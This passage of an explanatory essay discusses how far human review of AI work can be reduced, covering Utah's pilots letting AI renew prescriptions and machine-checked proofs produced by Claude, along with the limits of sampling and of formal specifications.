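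Nolla's waiver lasts 12 months and covers only the uses in the company's proposal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. That liability gives Nolla a reason to keep looking for mistakes after the state requires fewer checks.

However, a small trial cannot rule out rare harms. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and after 500 such patients it could still be as high as 0.6 percent. That would be far too high for a drug that occasionally kills. The uncertainty matters little for acne creams, which have a long safety record and whose effects patients can see within weeks. Nolla's physicians handle any treatment that is not a cream or gel.

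In Utah's earlier, riskier pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state has begun an independent review.

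Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" and warns that automatic prescription renewals are a bigger step than they seem. A doctor can notice at a renewal that a drug has stopped working. If the AI system misses such signs, every copy of it may miss them in the same way, and physicians who review a sample of cases will find the error only if they know what to look for.

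### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proof can reduce the need for human review much further. In formal verification, a programmer states exactly what a program must do and proves that it always does so. A computer then checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to read it. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

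*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof for the project. A person would need more than 30 years to read them at one line a second without sleeping.

People still have to check whether Claude proved the right thing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs, with inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of the computer. Within those limits, they show that the programs will not crash or misuse memory, but not that their answers are correct. A payment program, for example, can send money to the wrong account without crashing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing down what a program should do becomes the bottleneck. Their company sells help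 with that work, but the argument is sound regardless.

A proof can also rest on software that nobody has verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a file-compression program that had a complete proof of correctness in a language called Lean. Random inputs exposed a dangerous memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof had assumed would work.

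Neither method suits decisions whose effects are hard to define in advance and are also slow, rare or irreversible. A town deciding whether to allow a reactor cannot approve a hundred of them and check a sample later. Engineers could prove that the control software follows its specification, but residents would still have to decide how much risk to accept and from whom.
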